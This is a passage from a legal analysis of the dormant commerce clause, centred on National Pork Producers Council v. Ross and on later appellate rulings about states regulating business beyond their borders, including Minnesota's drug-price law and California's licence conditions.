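A state could win in *Kidd* and *Champlin*, and under Stone's mechanical test in *Parker*, simply because it had regulated before interstate commerce began. The Court rejected that defense in *Commonwealth Edison Co. v. Montana* (1981).

Montana taxed coal as companies mined it, at up to 30 per cent of the contract price, and about 90 per cent of the coal went to other states. The state's highest court held that the commerce clause did not apply, because mining came before any interstate trade. It relied on *Heisler*, the anthracite case that Judge Yankwich had used to defend the raisin program. Justice Thurgood Marshall disagreed, writing that a state tax or regulation that affects interstate commerce does not escape review merely because it falls on a local activity. He also disapproved the contrary statements in *Heisler*.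 The older rule had put too much weight on timing, since a state can burden outsiders just as effectively at the mine as at the border.

Montana won anyway, because it taxed coal at the same rate wherever the coal was going. The utilities that challenged the tax complained that people in other states paid most of it, but Marshall did not regard this as discrimination. He doubted that the commerce clause gives residents of one state a right to control how another state develops and uses up its resources. Three justices dissented, but the ruling considerably helps a state that limits production, because a challenger cannot prove discrimination just by showing that most of the customers live elsewhere.

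Because *Commonwealth Edison* was a tax case, a state might argue that direct limits on production still have the old immunity. *Northwest Central* makes that argument difficult. Kansas was plainly regulating production, and Brennan could have upheld its rule on that basis alone, as Butler had upheld Oklahoma's oil orders. Instead, he examined the rule for discrimination and then weighed its burdens and benefits. He relied on *Parker* only for its passage on congressional policy, not for its mechanical test.

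EBSCO's short reference entry *Kidd v. Pearson* describes the distinction between manufacturing and commerce as no longer valid. It is right that the distinction no longer protects state laws from dormant Commerce Clause challenges. The Court has not overruled *Kidd* or *Parker*, but their outcomes now need a different justification. A lawyer defending the raisin program today could still point out that California regulated the raisins before they entered interstate commerce, but the program would also have to survive a discrimination claim and *Pike* balancing.

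The change may make little practical difference for a moderate limit, since states usually win under *Pike*, but it matters more for a drastic one. When Iowa closed a distillery, Lamar did not need to consider how much alcohol other states would lose, but a court applying *Pike* may.

### When even discrimination survives

A state can defend an openly discriminatory law by proving that no less discriminatory means would serve its purpose, as Maine did in *Maine v. Taylor* (1986).

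Maine banned imports of live baitfish. Robert Taylor, who ran a bait business there, arranged to have 158,000 live golden shiners delivered from another state, and federal prosecutors charged him under a law against moving wildlife in violation of state rules. He argued that Maine's ban was unconstitutional. The trial judge heard scientific evidence on both sides and found that imported baitfish carried parasites that could infect Maine's wild fish. Shipments could also include foreign species that might disrupt the state's waters. Inspectors had no satisfactory way to check such large numbers of small fish for either problem.

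The Supreme Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one. Justice Harry Blackmun held that Maine did not have to wait before acting until scientists agreed on the danger or the damage happened. He also held that a workable inspection method that somebody might one day develop did not count as an available alternative. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that uncertainty about the risks and the alternatives should count against a discriminatory law.

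*Taylor* and *Hughes* both concerned small fish and conservation, but they differed mostly in what the state proved. Oklahoma could have limited the catch for everyone and had not tried. Maine used expert testimony to persuade a trial judge that only a ban would work. Maine's task was also easier because the parasites arrived with the imports. A state that bans exports has to explain why sending a product away does harm that using it at home does not. In *Sporhase*, the Court thought a very dry state might conceivably produce enough evidence to justify even a total ban on exporting water.

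## What did National Pork Producers Council v. Ross decide?

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned pork, which California buys almost entirely from other states, whereas the raisin program restricted a product that California supplied to the rest of the country. The state had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was, and the pork industry sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for California, five to four.

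The justices were unanimous on extraterritoriality but split over *Pike* balancing. The producers had to win two points for their case to continue. A different majority agreed with them on each point, but they lost because no majority agreed on both.

### Proposition 12 and the pork trade

California voters approved Proposition 12 in November 2018 with about 63 per cent of the vote. It forbids the sale in California of whole pork meat from a breeding pig confined "in a cruel manner", or from her immediate offspring. With some exceptions, confinement is cruel if the pig cannot lie down, stand up, fully extend her limbs or turn around freely.

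Supporters objected to farms that keep a pregnant pig for 16 weeks in a metal crate fitted to her size, move her to another barn to give birth, and then return her to a crate for the next pregnancy. They also told voters that crowding animals into dirty cages raised the risk of food poisoning. Opponents replied that existing methods kept the meat cleaner and protected pigs better, for example by stopping them from attacking one another.

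Two trade groups, the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued on behalf of their members. The trial judge dismissed the case early, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal, so the Supreme Court had only the facts the producers alleged.

The producers said that farmers would need between $290 million and $348 million to rebuild their sow housing and make up for lost productivity. Production costs at the farm would rise by more than $13 a pig, or 9.2 per cent. Because California imports almost all its pork, firms in other states would initially bear most of the expense.

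The effects would spread further because farmers sell pigs to large processors, who cut them up and send the parts to different buyers across the country. Processors supplying California would have to separate and trace the meat that met the state's standard, and some would have to invest heavily to do so. The producers acknowledged that 28 per cent of the industry had already moved pregnant pigs into some form of group housing, but said that even some of those farmers would have to change their methods again.

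Proposition 12 put the same burdens on California's pig farmers as on those in other states, and the producers conceded that the ban on discrimination was "not in issue here". That left them without the strongest ground for attacking a state law. They relied instead on a broad rule against controlling commerce in other states and, if that failed, on *Pike*.

### The three price cases

The producers argued that an "almost per se" (nearly automatic) rule forbids any state law that in practice controls commerce outside the state. They said the rule applied even though California's law favoured nobody. They drew it from three decisions about the prices of milk, liquor and beer.

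In *Baldwin* (1935), New York had guaranteed its dairy farmers a minimum price for milk. It also barred the sale of out-of-state milk unless the farmers who produced it had received the same minimum. An out-of-state farmer with better pasture or lower costs therefore could not win New York customers by charging less.

The other two cases concerned price affirmation, in which a seller must promise the state that it is not offering a lower price elsewhere. In *Brown-Forman Distillers Corp. v. New York State Liquor Authority* (1986), the Court struck down New York's requirement that liquor distillers affirm every month that their prices there were no higher than in other states. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), it struck down a Connecticut law that made out-of-state beer merchants affirm that they charged no more in Connecticut than in neighbouring states. These merchants could not cut their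 prices across the border without also cutting them in Connecticut, so Connecticut drinkers had less reason to shop elsewhere.

Some language in these decisions helped the producers. In *Healy*, the Court had criticised state control of commerce "occurring wholly outside" the state's boundaries. In *Brown-Forman*, it had said that a law addressed only to in-state sales could still be invalid if in practice it controlled prices elsewhere.

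Justice Gorsuch answered that these sentences had to be read alongside the facts of the cases. In all three, he wrote, the state had deliberately taken a competitive advantage away from out-of-state businesses. New York's milk law worked like a tariff, and its liquor law forced distillers from other states to give up any cost advantage over local rivals. Connecticut's law openly discriminated by applying only to firms that did business across state lines, and the Court had worried that neighbouring states would copy it in retaliation. Gorsuch noted that the Court had already described *Baldwin* and *Healy* in 2003 as decisions about price-control and price-affirmation laws, and that several federal appeals courts had read them the same way.

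He also considered what the producers' rule would do to other laws. State income taxes lead some people and companies to move. Environmental laws often determine where businesses build their factories. Libel, securities and franchise laws all influence conduct in other states. If such effects were enough to invalidate a law, judges would have grounds to strike down many ordinary statutes and no principle for choosing among them.

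This second argument is more convincing than the first. The sentence from *Brown-Forman* went further than banning protectionism, and Gorsuch had to narrow it. But the national economy is so interconnected that the producers' rule, taken literally, would have left states little they could safely regulate. Chief Justice John Roberts and the three justices who joined his opinion disagreed with Gorsuch about much else, but they accepted that many of the leading cases were about protectionism and that the precedents did not support an automatic rule. The producers therefore lost this argument nine to none.

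The Court did not hold that a state's power has no territorial limit. Proposition 12 applied only to meat that companies chose to sell in California. In a footnote, Gorsuch distinguished the measure from an Illinois law that directly regulated transactions entirely outside the state.

### What happened in *Pike*

The producers' other argument depended on how to read *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). Bruce Church grew unusually good cantaloupes at Parker, Arizona, on land it had spent more than $3 million developing. It had no packing shed there, so it sent the melons loose to its own sheds in Blythe, California, 31 miles away, where workers sorted them and packed them in containers bearing the California packer's name.

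In 1968 an Arizona official ordered the company to stop shipping uncrated melons out of the state. To comply, it would have had to build a packing plant in or near Parker for about $200,000. Arizona's packaging law was meant to stop growers from damaging the state's reputation with poor or deceptively packed fruit, but nobody accused this company of that. The official wanted buyers to know that the company's high-quality fruit came from Arizona.

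Justice Potter Stewart assumed that this aim was legitimate but called it "tenuous", and held that it could not justify making the company build a plant it did not need. He cared more about the kind of burden than about the cost, because the Court had long distrusted state laws that required a business to do work in the home state that it could do more efficiently elsewhere.

Stewart's general balancing formula in *Pike* is much broader than the facts of that case, and the justices in *Ross* disagreed about which to stress. Gorsuch, writing for a majority of five, stressed the facts. He said that *Pike* mainly helps judges detect protectionism that a law's text does not reveal. Arizona's order never mentioned out-of-state packers, but its effect was to move packing work from California to Arizona.

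Gorsuch acknowledged that the Court had struck down a few laws that did not discriminate. Most were rules for trucks and trains, such as a state rule on train length, where conflicting requirements can stop goods from moving. He left open the possibility of other challenges, but placed the pork producers' claim "well outside *Pike*'s heartland".

Roberts thought this account was too narrow. He believed *Pike* protects free trade in a national market, and he quoted Justice Jackson in *Hood*, the Boston milk case, on producers having access to every market in the country. He also noted that the Court had once used *Pike* to strike down a corporate takeover law that neither discriminated nor concerned transport.

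### Can judges weigh cruelty against cost?

Gorsuch then went further, in a passage that only Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Even if the producers were right about what *Pike* allows, he wrote, no court could weigh higher costs for some farmers and processors against the moral objections of California's voters and their concern for their own health. He repeated Justice Scalia's comparison of such a task to deciding whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. *Commerce in the Balance* (Jordan, 2024) describes this as a common objection to *Pike* balancing.

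To make the weighing easier, the producers argued that the law's benefits were close to nothing. They said that California had little interest in animals on Iowa farms and that the health claims were exaggerated. But they conceded that a state may sometimes ban the sale of goods it considers immoral, such as those made with child labour, wherever they come from, and that it may act against health risks that scientists only partly understand. Gorsuch thought these concessions covered Proposition 12. He thought reasonable people could disagree about whether the law was worth the money, and that in a democracy the choice belonged to voters and legislators. If the country needed one standard for pig farms, the industry could ask Congress for it, as it had already done several times without success.

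Six justices rejected the claim that judges cannot make such comparisons. Roberts pointed out that courts regularly do so in other fields, weighing clean streets against the freedom to hand out leaflets, and bodily privacy against the state's interest in having a surgeon recover evidence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed that courts can generally weigh unlike things, though she called the exercise difficult and delicate. Dorf (2023), in *Against Incommensurability in the Prop 12 Case and Beyond*, also disputed Gorsuch's reasoning, although he welcomed how seriously the Court had taken animal welfare.

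The majority view on this point seems to describe accurately what courts do. Under *Pike*, a judge decides only whether the burden is clearly too large, which doesn't require an exact value for each side and can sometimes be done without a common unit. Gorsuch's objection is strongest where a law's benefit is purely moral, because a judge who calls that benefit small is overruling the voters on a question of values. It is weaker where the benefit is fewer injuries or deaths, which is what a state would probably claim for a ban on dangerous AI models.

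### Petrol stations and pig farms

Gorsuch also concluded that the producers had not alleged the substantial burden that *Pike* requires. This time Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan joined him, but Barrett did not.

Justice Gorsuch relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). During the 1973 petrol shortage, Maryland received complaints that supplies were reaching some stations and not others. A state survey indicated that stations run by oil producers or refiners had received preferential treatment. Maryland then barred oil producers from running petrol stations in the state. It had no oil producers of its own, so the companies that had to give up their stations were all from out of state, and some threatened to leave the Maryland market.

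The Court upheld the law. Companies from other states that sold petrol but did not produce it could still open stations in Maryland and take over the lost business. The Court held that the commerce clause protects the interstate market, not particular firms or their preferred "methods of operation".

Gorsuch thought the pork producers were in much the same position. A farmer could give all his pigs more space, keep the pigs destined for California separate, or stop selling there. If some farmers withdrew, others outside California could take their customers. A group of smaller producers had told the Court they welcomed the chance to compete with the big processors. Higher prices for Californians did not count as a burden on interstate commerce, because Californians had voted for the law. And the producers had not plausibly alleged that shoppers in other states would pay more.

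Roberts answered that the producers had alleged something worse than the cost of compliance. He cited a 1959 case in which Illinois required trucks to carry an unusual type of mudguard. Each set cost about $30 or more, but the Court had also considered the delay and danger when drivers changed mudguards on entering the state, which took two to four hours. Roberts treated these effects on trade as a separate kind of harm.

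According to Roberts, the equivalent harm in the pork trade fell on farmers who did not want to sell to California, whereas Exxon had chosen to do business in Maryland. The producers alleged that the national market was so interconnected that nearly every farmer would have to follow California's rules, since part of any pig might be sold there. They also alleged that group housing would spread disease among pigs and make generations of knowledge about raising them useless.

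Much of this dispute depends on whether processors can keep Californian pork separate at a tolerable cost, which nobody had yet tried to prove. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought separation practically impossible. Gorsuch cited briefs reporting that several large processors had begun to adapt or planned to. Roberts's position fits the early stage of the case better, because a judge who has heard no evidence should not usually choose between two plausible accounts of how an industry works. Barrett agreed with Roberts that the alleged costs were pervasive and would fall mostly outside California.

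### How the producers lost with a majority on each point

To continue with their *Pike* claim, the producers needed the Court to accept both that judges could weigh Proposition 12's costs against its benefits and that the alleged burden was substantial. The votes below come from the Court's official summary, which lists the justices who joined each part of the opinions.

| Justices | Can judges weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Vote on the *Pike* claim |
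|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Return to the lower court |
| **Total** | **6 yes, 3 no** | **5 yes, 4 no** | **5 dismiss, 4 return** |

The six justices who thought judges could do the weighing were Sotomayor, Kagan and the four partial dissenters. The five who saw a substantial burden were Barrett and the same four. Only those four held both views, one vote short of a majority. Barrett wrote that she would have let the claim proceed if she had thought the costs and benefits could be compared.

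The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Voting Paradox Case (Pork Division)* describes *Ross* as a "Tidewater voting paradox", in which the outcome conflicts with the legal rules the justices adopted. If the Court had voted on each question separately and then applied the answers, the case would have gone back to the Ninth Circuit. But the justices vote on the outcome, and five voted to dismiss for reasons they did not all share.

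Even a win for the pork producers would not have ended Proposition 12. Roberts would only have sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit to decide whether the law's burden on interstate commerce was clearly excessive compared with its benefits, and none of the nine justices said that it was.

The table also suggests two ways a future challenger might do better before the same justices. The challenger could choose a law whose benefits are mainly economic, so that Barrett would regard them as comparable with the costs. With her vote, the four partial dissenters would have a majority. Or the challenger could present stronger facts about harm to the national market and so persuade Sotomayor or Kagan. In either case, the challenger would still have to win the weighing of costs against benefits.

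### The argument about large states

Kavanaugh joined Roberts's opinion and wrote a separate one that no other justice joined. He accepted that a state may regulate its own farms and set health and safety standards for goods sold within its borders. But he argued that California was using access to its market to decide how farmers in Iowa, Minnesota and North Carolina should treat their animals, even though those states allowed the practices it condemned. California buys about 13 per cent of the country's pork, which is too much for many farmers to give up.

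Justice Kavanaugh feared that states would close their markets to one another over moral disagreements, which he thought the framers had meant to prevent. One state might refuse fruit picked by immigrants who were in the country unlawfully, and another might refuse goods made by workers who earned less than $20 an hour. A third might shut out companies for paying, or not paying, for their employees' abortions. He added that such laws might violate other parts of the Constitution, including the clause that requires states to respect one another's laws, though he took no position on whether those arguments would succeed.

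Gorsuch replied to both dissenting opinions in another passage that only Thomas and Barrett joined. He noted that many states ban the sale of horsemeat for human consumption, which shrinks the national market for it. Some states also ban fireworks or plastic shopping bags. If harm to the market were enough to support a legal challenge, he argued, one unhappy producer could ask a judge to overturn any of these laws, and anything sold in one state might have to be sold in all of them.

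The horsemeat example weakens Roberts's argument less than it seems to. He said he was concerned with laws that force compliance on producers who do not want to sell in the state, and a horsemeat ban does not affect a butcher who has no customers there. He would also have required a court to find the burden clearly excessive before striking down a law.

Gorsuch's reply to Kavanaugh is stronger. If Proposition 12 is suspect because California's market is too valuable to leave, then a small state like Wyoming could pass the same law without difficulty, and Californians would have less power than Wyomingites over what their own shops sell. Gorsuch considered this inconsistent with the equality of the states. Still, Kavanaugh was right that large states have more influence. Companies will often stop supplying a small state that sets an unusual standard, while a large state can change the whole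 industry.

Gorsuch also objected that the dissenters had counted harm to pigs and to farming traditions as burdens on commerce, which even the producers had not asked the Court to do. Roberts argued that these harms were economic, only difficult to measure. Barrett joined Gorsuch's criticism of the dissenters' approach but agreed with them that the alleged burden was substantial.

### What binds other courts

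Lower courts must follow the points on which a majority of the justices agreed. Legal Planet's *Has the Supreme Court Declared Open Season on Interstate Commerce?* (2023) observed that some of the ruling is clear but that judges would struggle to apply it to new cases.

In its clearest holding, the Court unanimously rejected a nearly automatic rule against state laws based on their practical effects in other states. The five-justice majority also reaffirmed that purposeful discrimination against out-of-state businesses is the central concern of the dormant commerce clause. It held that *Pike* cases usually involve either hidden discrimination or the means of interstate transport. It told judges to use "extreme caution" before blocking a nondiscriminatory state law, and to act only where the violation is clear. It also refused to stop a state from regulating the sale of an ordinary consumer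 good within its borders on equal terms.

The argument that judges cannot weigh economic costs against moral benefits is not binding, because only three justices accepted it. The same three supported Gorsuch's replies to the dissenters. *Pike* balancing therefore survives in its traditional form, as Kavanaugh emphasised when he counted six justices in favour of keeping it.

The precedential status of the *Exxon* reasoning is less clear. Four justices relied on it to conclude that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. Kavanaugh disagreed with them but described their reasoning as the controlling precedent on the *Pike* claim. Gorsuch wrote in a footnote that the decision depended equally on the *Exxon* reasoning and the argument about weighing, since neither had five votes alone. But only Thomas and Barrett joined the part of his opinion containing that footnote, so it is not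 binding either.

When no single line of reasoning has a majority, lower courts generally follow the narrowest ground among the justices who supported the result, under *Marks v. United States* (1977). The *Exxon* reasoning is probably narrower because it leaves *Pike* unchanged and depends on what one group of plaintiffs alleged, whereas the argument about weighing would rule out a whole class of claims. Awkwardly, a judge who follows the *Exxon* reasoning must treat the producers' allegations as too weak, although five justices thought them strong enough.

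A challenger who brings the same allegations against a similar sales law should expect to lose, but one with better evidence of harm to the national market may get further. Kavanaugh thought a properly argued *Pike* claim might succeed even against Proposition 12, or at least survive a motion to dismiss.

### The same nine justices

The nine justices who decided *Ross* are all still on the Court as of December 2026, so the vote count in the case still reflects the Court's current membership. The Supreme Court's *Justices* page shows that they have served together since 30 June 2022.

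The most likely change involves Justice Samuel Alito, one of the four partial dissenters. Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026) reported in October that he was considering retirement but would stay for the current term. After Democrats won control of the Senate in November, he told people close to him that he did not plan to leave immediately, according to a New York Times report cited in Political Wire's *Alito Will Not Retire From Supreme Court Immediately* (2026).

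If Alito did leave and his successor agreed with Gorsuch on both questions, five justices would still support traditional *Pike* balancing. But only four would think that allegations like the pork producers' showed a substantial burden, and three would send such a case back for balancing, so a challenger would need two more votes instead of one.

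## Can a state still be stopped from regulating business in other states?

Courts can still stop a state from regulating business in other states, but on narrower grounds than many lawyers assumed before *Ross*. A law is vulnerable if it directly governs deals made in other states, particularly between people with no tie to the state that passed it. It does not fail merely because it leads people elsewhere to change how they work. Federal judges have disagreed since 2023 about what else the rule covers, and the justices have raised the possibility that it belongs in another part of the Constitution.

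### The Illinois takeover law

*Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) began when MITE, a Delaware corporation run from Connecticut, offered to buy all the stock of Chicago Rivet & Machine, an Illinois company, for $28 a share, about $4 above the market price. Illinois required anyone making such an offer to register it with the state and wait 20 business days before putting it to shareholders. The Illinois Secretary of State could also hold a hearing, with no deadline, and block an offer he considered unfair. MITE sued instead of registering.

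About 27 per cent of Chicago Rivet's shareholders lived in Illinois, but the state claimed the power to stop MITE from buying shares from owners anywhere. Its law covered a bid for any company that met two of three conditions: a head office in Illinois, incorporation there, or at least a tenth of its capital there. Illinois could therefore block an offer even if it involved no Illinois shareholders.

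Justice Byron White, relying partly on *Shafer*, the second North Dakota wheat case, wrote that a state may regulate interstate commerce incidentally but not directly. The Court had upheld ordinary state securities laws because they applied only to sales inside the state, but Illinois was controlling sales between people in other states. White reasoned that if Illinois could halt a nationwide offer, every other state could too, and together they would stifle the trade.

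Only three other justices joined that passage, so it did not become binding law. A fifth justice, Lewis Powell, joined White's separate holding that the law also failed *Pike* balancing. White wrote that Illinois could protect its own investors but had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere, so for out-of-state sales there was "nothing to be weighed in the balance" on the state's side. He also found the benefit to Illinois investors mostly speculative, because federal law already gave them similar protection.

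The *Pike* holding in *MITE* gets less attention than the passage on direct regulation, but a majority of the Court joined it. It helps challengers because a state that interferes with out-of-state transactions may be unable to justify the burden by pointing to benefits for nonresidents.

### What the *Ross* footnote preserves

The pork producers cited *MITE* to support their nearly automatic rule. Justice Gorsuch answered in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion that the Illinois law had "directly regulated out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State", which Proposition 12 did not do.

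Five justices joined the part of the opinion that contains this footnote. But Gorsuch was explaining why *MITE* did not help the producers, and he did not say that every law like the Illinois one must be struck down. He also noted that some scholars thought *MITE* was about the territorial limits of state power, not commerce.

The words "no connection" are hard to apply. MITE's offer was clearly connected to Illinois, because MITE was trying to buy an Illinois company. The people with no connection were the shareholders in other states who might have sold to it. A state can argue that the footnote doesn't cover a law if the state has any real connection to the company it regulates. A challenger can reply that the state must have a connection to the particular transaction.

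A state law that affects business elsewhere is different from one that commands conduct elsewhere. An Iowa farmer who keeps his sows in crates does not break California law, although he cannot sell their meat in California. If California fined him for using the crates, it would be regulating his farm in Iowa. This difference does not depend on the size of the cost. Proposition 12 may cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars, but a $50 fine for using a crate in Iowa would be much harder to defend. A court can start by asking which act triggers the penalty and where that act takes place.

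Even the limit on commands may have an exception. Gorsuch recalled that a state may not prosecute another state's citizen for acts outside its jurisdiction unless those acts were meant to cause harm inside it and did so. White had taken a stricter view of commerce in *MITE*, writing that a state could not apply its statute to transactions wholly outside the state, even if they had effects inside it. *Ross* did not resolve that tension, which could matter a great deal to a state that says it is responding to a danger from beyond its borders.

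### California's losses over art and medical waste

California has twice lost cases of this kind in the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal trial courts in the state.

The earlier dispute concerned a 1976 California statute that required sellers of fine art to pay the artist a royalty of 5 per cent of the price if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. Artists sued Sotheby's, Christie's and eBay for unpaid royalties, including those on sales outside the state for Californian owners. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc.* (2015), an enlarged panel of Ninth Circuit judges struck down the clause covering sellers who lived in California.

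The majority imagined a Californian with a part-time apartment in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. California's statute would require her to pay the artist a royalty even if the sculpture, the artist and the buyer had never been to California. The majority held that her residence could not justify regulating that sale, but it left in place the state's rule for sales inside California. The legislature's lawyers had predicted this result before the statute passed.

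A partial dissent agreed that California could not impose duties on New York auction houses for sales in New York, but argued that the state could make its own residents share the proceeds they received, because that would not regulate the sale itself. *Ross* has made that argument somewhat stronger. The majority in the auction case had relied on a broad sentence from *Healy*, the beer-price case, which Gorsuch later confined to its context. A Californian seller also plainly has a connection to California.

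Judge Ferdinand Fernandez wrote the opinion in the other case, *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018). Daniels, an Illinois company, handled used needles and other medical waste at a plant in Fresno. California generally requires medical waste produced in the state to be incinerated, but by 2014 no incinerator in the state could take this waste. Daniels had been sending it to Baltimore to be burned, but switched to cheaper plants in Kentucky and Indiana, which used other methods that those states allowed. California fined Daniels $618,000 for 618 violations.

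Fernandez upheld a preliminary injunction against the state. He wrote that California was trying to control what happened to the waste after it left the state, and that nothing suggested that treating it in Kentucky or Indiana had any effect in California. If California could do this, it could regulate the use or disposal of anything that originated there, anywhere in the country. It made no difference that Daniels ran a plant in California and had accepted a permit requiring it to obey the state's waste law.

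### Fuel standards and casino investments

California won when it regulated fuel used inside the state. Its Low Carbon Fuel Standard scores fuels by the greenhouse gases released over their whole life, including during production, so ethanol from a Midwestern plant can get a worse score because of how the plant operates. Farm and fuel groups argued that California was regulating those plants. The Ninth Circuit held that the standard was not extraterritorial regulation, according to Justia's summary of *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2013).

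After California revised the standard, the farm groups challenged it again, adding the argument that it violated the federal structure of the Constitution. According to ELR's summary of *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2019), the court saw the standard as a way to limit harm inside California from products sold there. The court also found no reason, according to the summary, to look beyond the commerce clause for limits on the state.

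*Rocky Mountain* is still good law, and *Ross* strengthened it. The laws in both cases set conditions on a product used or sold in California, and the producer can avoid them by selling elsewhere.

The art and waste rulings are less secure, as Judge Daniel Bress's opinion for the Ninth Circuit in *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025) showed. California permits cardrooms, where customers play against one another and pay a fee to use the premises, but it generally bans casinos outside tribal land. It also denies a cardroom licence to anyone who controls, or owns more than 1 per cent of, a business offering casino-style gambling in any state. Three Californian cardroom operators who wanted to invest in casinos elsewhere sued.

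Bress ruled for California. He reasoned that the state was deciding who could run a cardroom within its borders and was not regulating casino investment by people who did not run one. He compared the rule to the choice Maryland forced on oil companies in *Exxon*. The operators also had obvious connections to California, so they could not rely on the *Ross* footnote.

The *Pike* claim failed because the rule affected only a small group of people. Bress added that a nondiscriminatory law can still create a substantial burden if states impose inconsistent rules on an activity that is "inherently national" or needs uniform regulation. Gambling does not qualify, because states have long made their own rules for it.

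*Flynt* gives states a potentially powerful tool, the licence condition. California could not forbid someone to buy a casino in Nevada, but it could make staying out of the casino business a condition of a Californian licence. It is unclear how far this reasoning extends, since Daniels also held a Californian permit and still won. Bress distinguished the two cases by what the state was trying to protect. California wanted to keep gambling interests out of cardrooms operating in the state, whereas the medical waste had already left the state. A licence condition is therefore probably safer when the out-of-state activity affects how the licensed business operates in the state.

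California argued that *Ross* had undermined both *Sam Francis* and *Daniels Sharpsmart*. Bress said the court did not need to decide that question, so both remain binding precedent in the circuit. A later three-judge panel could normally abandon them only if they were clearly irreconcilable with a Supreme Court decision. Their results still fit *MITE* fairly well, because California was regulating sales and waste treatment in other states. Their reasoning is more open to challenge, because both opinions relied on *Healy*'s broad language and protected people or companies with real links to California.

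### Minnesota's limit on drug prices

The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, has read *Ross* more favourably to challengers. Judge Jonathan Kobes wrote its 2025 opinion in the generic-drug case, *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General*. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* describes the opinion as one of the first major appellate rulings on extraterritoriality after the pork decision.

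Minnesota had barred manufacturers from imposing an "excessive price increase" on generic or off-patent drugs that reached consumers in the state. The limit included a $30 cap on the increase for a 30-day supply. It applied only to manufacturers, not to wholesalers or pharmacies. Neither the manufacturers in the suit nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. The manufacturers sold in bulk under national contracts and did not control where wholesalers sent the drugs.

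Minnesota stressed that a manufacturer was liable only if its drugs ended up in the state. But it conceded that it could penalise a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota. This badly weakened its case, and Kobes held that the state was probably controlling the price of sales that took place entirely outside Minnesota. He upheld an order blocking the law while the case continued.

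He read *Ross* as preserving the older rule against controlling prices in other states, and held that a challenger relying on that rule does not have to prove discrimination. He also compared the law to the one in *MITE*, even though the manufacturers held Minnesota licences. So in his view, a licence is not enough of a connection for a state to regulate a separate sale elsewhere.

This is a debatable reading of *Ross*. Gorsuch treated the price cases as about protectionism, and Minnesota was not protecting any drug makers of its own. But he said that the Fourth Circuit, among other lower courts, had read those cases correctly in *Frosh*, which struck down a very similar Maryland law in 2018.

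The comparison with *MITE* is the stronger part of the opinion. Minnesota punished the manufacturer for the price of an out-of-state sale, while Proposition 12 prohibits a sale inside California. A state that instead limited what pharmacies could charge its residents would have a much better defence, although the pharmacies might then bear the cost.

### Whether the circuits disagree

Minnesota asked the Eighth Circuit to reconsider. Its *Petition for Rehearing or Rehearing En Banc* (2025) argued that the panel had departed from *Ross*, *Flynt* and a 2024 Third Circuit decision, *New Jersey Staffing Alliance v. Fais*, and asked the court to decide whether a separate extraterritoriality doctrine still existed. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025) reported that the court denied the petition on 1 August in a two-sentence order that gave no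 reasons.

The Eighth and Ninth Circuits disagree about the theory. In the Ninth, Judge Bress read the price cases as depending on a discriminatory purpose, with no separate rule against extraterritorial laws. In the Eighth, Judge Kobes thought a state could violate the commerce clause by controlling prices in other states even if it favoured nobody. But the two results are compatible, because California set the terms of a local licence, while Minnesota penalised prices charged in other states. The Ninth Circuit has also left open the possibility that a law directly regulating out-of-state transactions is invalid.

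A sharper conflict could come from Illinois, which also has a law against steep drug-price increases. A federal trial judge refused to block it in 2025, finding that it probably did not violate the extraterritoriality principle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices*. The manufacturers appealed to the Seventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported them in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). If Illinois wins, two appeals courts would disagree about similar laws, which often persuades the Supreme Court to take a case.

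Companies are also trying to extend *Ellison* beyond price caps. Courthouse News reported that a lawyer challenging Missouri's law on discounted drugs told the Eighth Circuit that the ruling applied directly, because Missouri too was regulating manufacturers. The Ninth Circuit's *Peridot Tree WA, Inc. v. WA State LCB* (2026), also by Bress, rejected challenges to cannabis licensing rules in Washington and Sacramento, but that dispute was about discrimination, so it does not help with this question.

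### Whether the limit belongs in another clause

The Volokh Conspiracy observed that the dormant commerce clause would no longer serve as a "Territoriality Clause" after *Ross*, but that even Gorsuch assumed something in the Constitution must limit states' power to regulate beyond their borders. He mentioned the Due Process Clause, the Full Faith and Credit Clause and the Constitution's general structure.

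The choice of clause matters in practice because Congress can authorise state laws that the dormant commerce clause would otherwise forbid, but it cannot authorise violations of due process. An argument based on a different clause might also persuade judges who reject the dormant commerce clause. Justice Thomas, who is one of them, joined the part of *Ross* that recognises territorial limits on the states.

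**Due process** is the most familiar alternative. In *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Shutts* (1985), which Gorsuch cited, the Supreme Court refused to let Kansas apply its own law to disputes over gas leases that had no connection to Kansas. A state may apply its law only if it has enough contact with the parties or events that doing so is neither arbitrary nor unfair. White had used similar ideas in *MITE* when he compared the limits on a state's legislature with the limits on its courts' power over people elsewhere. The Due Process Clause would protect a company with no ties to the state, but it would do less for one with an office or a licence there. The due process test also does not depend on how much a law disrupts the national market.

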